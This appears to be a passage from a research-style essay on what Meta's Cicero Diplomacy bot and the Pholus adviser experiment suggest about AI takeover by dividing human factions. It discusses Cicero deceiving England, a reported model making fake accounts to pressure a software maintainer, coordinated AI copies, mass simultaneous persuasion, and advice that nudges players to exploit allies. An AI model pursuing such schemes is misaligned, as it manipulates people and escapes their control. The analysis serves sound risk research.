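The fixed end in 1908 is the most disputed feature. Zvi Mowshowitz thought it helped Cicero, because the game stopped before the bot's poor grasp of long-term relationships could hurt it. A co-author of the Cicero paper, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, commented on his blog that the early end had hurt Cicero because it handles endgames well, and pointed to Diplodocus's success in games without a fixed end date. Mowshowitz then added these objections to his post. Diplodocus's record weakens the idea that strong results depended on a fixed end date, but players in its games couldn't exchange messages, so those games can't show how conversations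 with a known AI would develop over many years.

The end date matters to the takeover argument mostly because of how it affected Cicero's allies. A player who helps Cicero grow from five centers to ten and gains two in the process can collect their points when the game ends in 1908, without worrying about what Cicero might have done in 1912. Real politics has no such end date, and someone who helps a stronger power grow has to live with it afterward. People may therefore be more cautious about such deals there than in Diplomacy.

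Several other differences point the same way:

- Every player in Diplomacy needs allies to make progress, so an offer of alliance is normal and welcome. Most people and countries can refuse one and carry on trading peacefully.
- A center that one player gains is one that somebody else can't have. In an economy, groups can often do better together, which makes a gain at a neighbor's expense less tempting.
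- Cicero began with three or four centers, as everyone did. Its neighbors had a reason to deal with it from the first turn, whereas an AI without property or legal standing would first need someone to give it something to trade.
- The players had no courts, contracts or shared institutions. Countries have treaties, joint commands and inspectors, which make it easier to stay united against a common threat.

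Institutions could sometimes help the AI. If it acted through a company, it could reassure a nervous partner with a contract that a court would enforce. But a contract may not reassure the partner of an AI that is growing fast, because the partner can see that the AI will soon be strong enough to ignore the agreement, just as the ally in the table can see the leader approaching 17.

### What Cicero lacked

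The games also lacked several things that would make an AI more dangerous. Cicero's language model was small even in 2022. Newer models have changed political opinions more than expert human persuaders did, though no one has yet shown that they can persuade a rival to make sacrifices to help them. The researchers also tried to keep Cicero from lying about its moves. A system without that restriction could choose lies for their effect on the listener.

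It is unclear how much freedom to lie would have helped Cicero, since Meta's simulations showed no clear benefit from it and good players lie sparingly. The restriction on lying probably hurt Cicero more in single decisive moments than over whole games.

Its offers were also very limited. Cicero could promise a unit's support or a quiet border, and little else. A more capable AI might offer money, software, scientific results or weapons, and it could offer them to people who have no quarrel with anyone and never find out who will pay for their gain. In Diplomacy, an army that supports one ally can't support another on the same turn. A useful program can go to a hundred allies at once. (An ally with better weapons is also a more dangerous ally, so this kind of generosity has its own risks for the AI.)

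Cicero had no copies of itself on its side either. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organized, several copies usually played at the same board, but each played for its own score. If the leader with 10 units and the ally with 8 were copies that shared a goal, no outside offer could break their 18-unit coalition, and the humans would lose their best defense in the table. Diplomacy's rules forbid this kind of cooperation, and whether copies of a real system would share a goal so completely is an open question.

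An AI can also pretend to be several people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a model that, during a test, created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, who refused to approve its code.

Cicero did have an advantage in attention, and that advantage would grow with scale. According to Mowshowitz, the core skill of online Diplomacy is talking a lot. Each player has limited time for six others, so people write long, thoughtful messages to those they want as allies and curt ones to those they mean to attack. A program can send detailed answers to all six for the entire game without tiring, and so look like a committed friend to everyone.

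A commenter on the post took this further, suggesting that an AI that had stopped pretending to cooperate with humanity might hold such conversations with every living person at once, or at least with everyone who mattered. Cicero is a modest precedent, since in later games it wrote nearly twice as many messages as a human player.

More conversations also give an AI's partners more chances to expose it. Six partners form 15 pairs who could compare what the AI has told them, while 1,000 partners form 499,500. In the North Sea plot, Germany could have ended the scheme by showing England a single message. Cicero's six conversations relied on slightly different plans at times, and a system with thousands of conversations would have to keep its promises consistent across all of them. Talking to everyone at once is therefore most useful to an AI whose partners would learn nothing damaging by comparing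 its messages, or distrust each other too much to compare them.

### Those who were alarmed and those who shrugged

Writers on catastrophic risk have mostly cited Cicero as an example of deception. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares it to politicians who promise popular policies before an election and abandon them once in office, because deception can be crucial to winning or gaining power in both cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses the plot against England as an example of dangerous capabilities. It calls the plot premeditated, but it defines deception as a mismatch between a model's internal representations and its output, and nobody has published Cicero's plans.

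Park and colleagues link deception more directly to takeover. They argue that it strengthens both soft power (appeal, prestige and persuasion) and hard power (violence, threats and economic coercion). Their examples of soft power include AI companions, religions led by AI and media campaigns. Each could win an AI followers and so give it a faction of its own.

The focus on deception leaves out Germany's part in the North Sea plot. Cicero misled England, but it seems to have dealt fairly openly with Germany, which joined the attack because doing so served its interests. Dividing people requires one side to accept an offer, and that offer can be honest. If so, making AI systems truthful would protect the victims of some schemes but wouldn't stop the AI from recruiting the people who benefit.

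The best case for alarm is that in 2022, a small language model attached to a planner got people to coordinate attacks on other people in a game that combines conversation, bargaining and strategy. That case holds whether or not Cicero lied. A commenter on *On the Diplomacy AI* stressed this combination of skills, and thought Cicero would seem much more like an agent to laypeople than earlier models, which they could regard as tools. Better language, more resources and longer memory were obvious next steps, and developers have since taken most of them.

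The planner is the weak point in this argument. Most of Cicero's advantage came from choosing good moves, which was possible because Diplomacy has a fixed map, a list of legal orders and a score, and because Cicero could practice against itself. Nobody can list every possible move in a trade dispute or a coup, or replay one a million times. General-purpose models can now play the full game without a special planner, but those tested in 2025 were unreliable at it. To do in politics what Cicero did in Diplomacy, an AI would need to be good at strategy where the rules are unknown, and Cicero's league games provide no evidence about whether one can be.

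Others thought the result hardly mattered. One commenter argued that Cicero's kind of deception would not carry over to other versions of Diplomacy, let alone to real life. The commenter thought any AI that could deceive people in the real world would get that ability from much stronger social reasoning, not from tinkering with a game-playing language model. Jonathan Gratch, quoted in the news story reprinted by USC ICT, called the work impressive but doubted how much the dialogue had contributed. He noted that experts had found about 10% of the messages inconsistent with Cicero's plan or the state of the game. Mowshowitz wrote that he had barely changed his mind about AI, because his surprises in one direction canceled out those in the other.

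The skeptics have largely been right about the technology. Today's persuasive models did not grow out of Cicero, and its elaborate structure of intents and filters now looks like a detour. But the games are also evidence about people, and that evidence still applies even though the software is outdated. Players under time pressure made deals against third parties with a stranger whose identity they had not checked, based on a few friendly and specific messages. They would presumably do the same with a better program. However, they were playing a board game, where a bad ally could ruin an evening but do no lasting harm, so the games are weak evidence of what people would risk when the stakes are real.

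Two other commenters drew opposite lessons from Cicero's cooperative style. One was encouraged that a cooperative AI did best even in a game about destroying rivals. The other found it depressing that Meta was proud of a system that uses cooperative talk to form alliances and eliminate enemies. The second reading fits Diplomacy better. Cicero cooperated with some players because it was competing with others, and there was no agreement under which all seven players could have won.

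Park and colleagues suggest that an ethics board might have steered Meta toward a purely collaborative game. Such a game would not have rewarded betrayal, but researchers would have learned nothing from it about how an AI treats its partners once their interests diverge, which is what people worried about AI allies most need to know.

### When every faction has its own adviser

An AI can affect how people divide into factions without being a player itself. The Spectator took Cicero as a demonstration that computers can learn to "talk, understand and scheme like the rest of us". If so, leaders may want such a system on their side. Park and colleagues think successors to Cicero may advise politicians and business leaders, and worry that these systems would increase deception in public life without anyone asking for it.

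In an experiment reported in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) put Cicero in this role by turning it into an adviser called Pholus. During a game, Pholus suggests to a human player the orders and messages Cicero would choose in the player's position. It updates these suggestions whenever the player sends a message, and the player decides which to use.

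The researchers ran 12 games with 41 people, two to five in each game. Some were veterans from Diplomacy sites and tournaments, and others were board game enthusiasts who had never played Diplomacy and didn't know its rules. Each turn, the software randomly gave every player advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither. These are the shares of suggestions that players accepted:

| | Suggested moves | Suggested messages |
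|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Gu and colleagues then estimated how each kind of advice related to the centers a player gained or lost on a turn. Players did best with both kinds of advice and slightly better than usual with move advice alone. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centers a turn, which would add up to 0.7 over a game of 14 movement turns. Message advice alone was associated with worse results. This fits the other evidence that Cicero's strength was in its moves, and suggests that its messages are of little use to someone who doesn't know the plan behind them.

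Novices benefited most from the advice. People who barely knew the rules would normally expect to lose centers and perhaps drop out early. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games novices finished with more centers than they started with. The researchers conclude that advice brought novices up to the level of veterans.

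A lone AI has a smaller advantage if its opponents have comparable help, which matters for the takeover argument. In the 12 games with advisers, Cicero also filled the empty seats and won eight. If the 41 people took one seat each, Cicero held 43 of the 84 seats. Equal chances would then have given it about six wins, so eight could easily be luck. In the 24 games without advisers, it won 20, when equal chances would have given it 14. The comparison is rough because 12 games are few and players had advice on only some turns, but it fits the expectation that human factions with good advisers would be harder to outmaneuver.

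Advisers could also help factions see through a scheme. An English player with a copy of Cicero's planner could have used it to work out what France and Germany stood to gain in the North Sea, regardless of what France had promised.

But the same experiment gives reasons for concern about the advice itself. In one game, a player acting as Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. Pholus suggested evasive replies, including "I thought you were lying". The player ignored them and instead persuaded Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, which then held against Russia's attacks. This is a single example, but it is the kind of advice that Park and colleagues feared.

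The researchers also noticed that when a player wanted to ally with a neighbor, Pholus sometimes recommended moves that the neighbor would see as hostile. They suspect that the advice fit Cicero's objective better than the player's. Cicero looked for the orders that would score best for one country in a competitive game, and a player willing to give up some individual gain for a lasting partnership had no way to tell it that.

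If every faction relied on an adviser like this, each might hear that its best move was to take advantage of an ally. The factions would then fight more, even though no AI had planned it or stood to gain from it. This would divide people, but it would put an AI in charge only if the advisers had aims of their own and some way to pursue them together. A single system that advised several rivals would be well placed to do this, since it could learn each side's plans and adjust its advice to the others. Cicero could not see every side's plans, because two other players could always talk privately.

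People seem less likely to follow such advice the more they know. The veterans rejected more than nine in ten of the suggested moves. Novices accepted about a third, but they did not follow the advice blindly. Their planned orders matched 80% of the suggested ones at the start of a turn and about 70% by the end, after they had talked to the other players. A leader with experienced staff might use an AI adviser much as the veterans did. A faction that is losing or new to the game has the most to gain from the advice and is the least able to notice when it serves somebody else.
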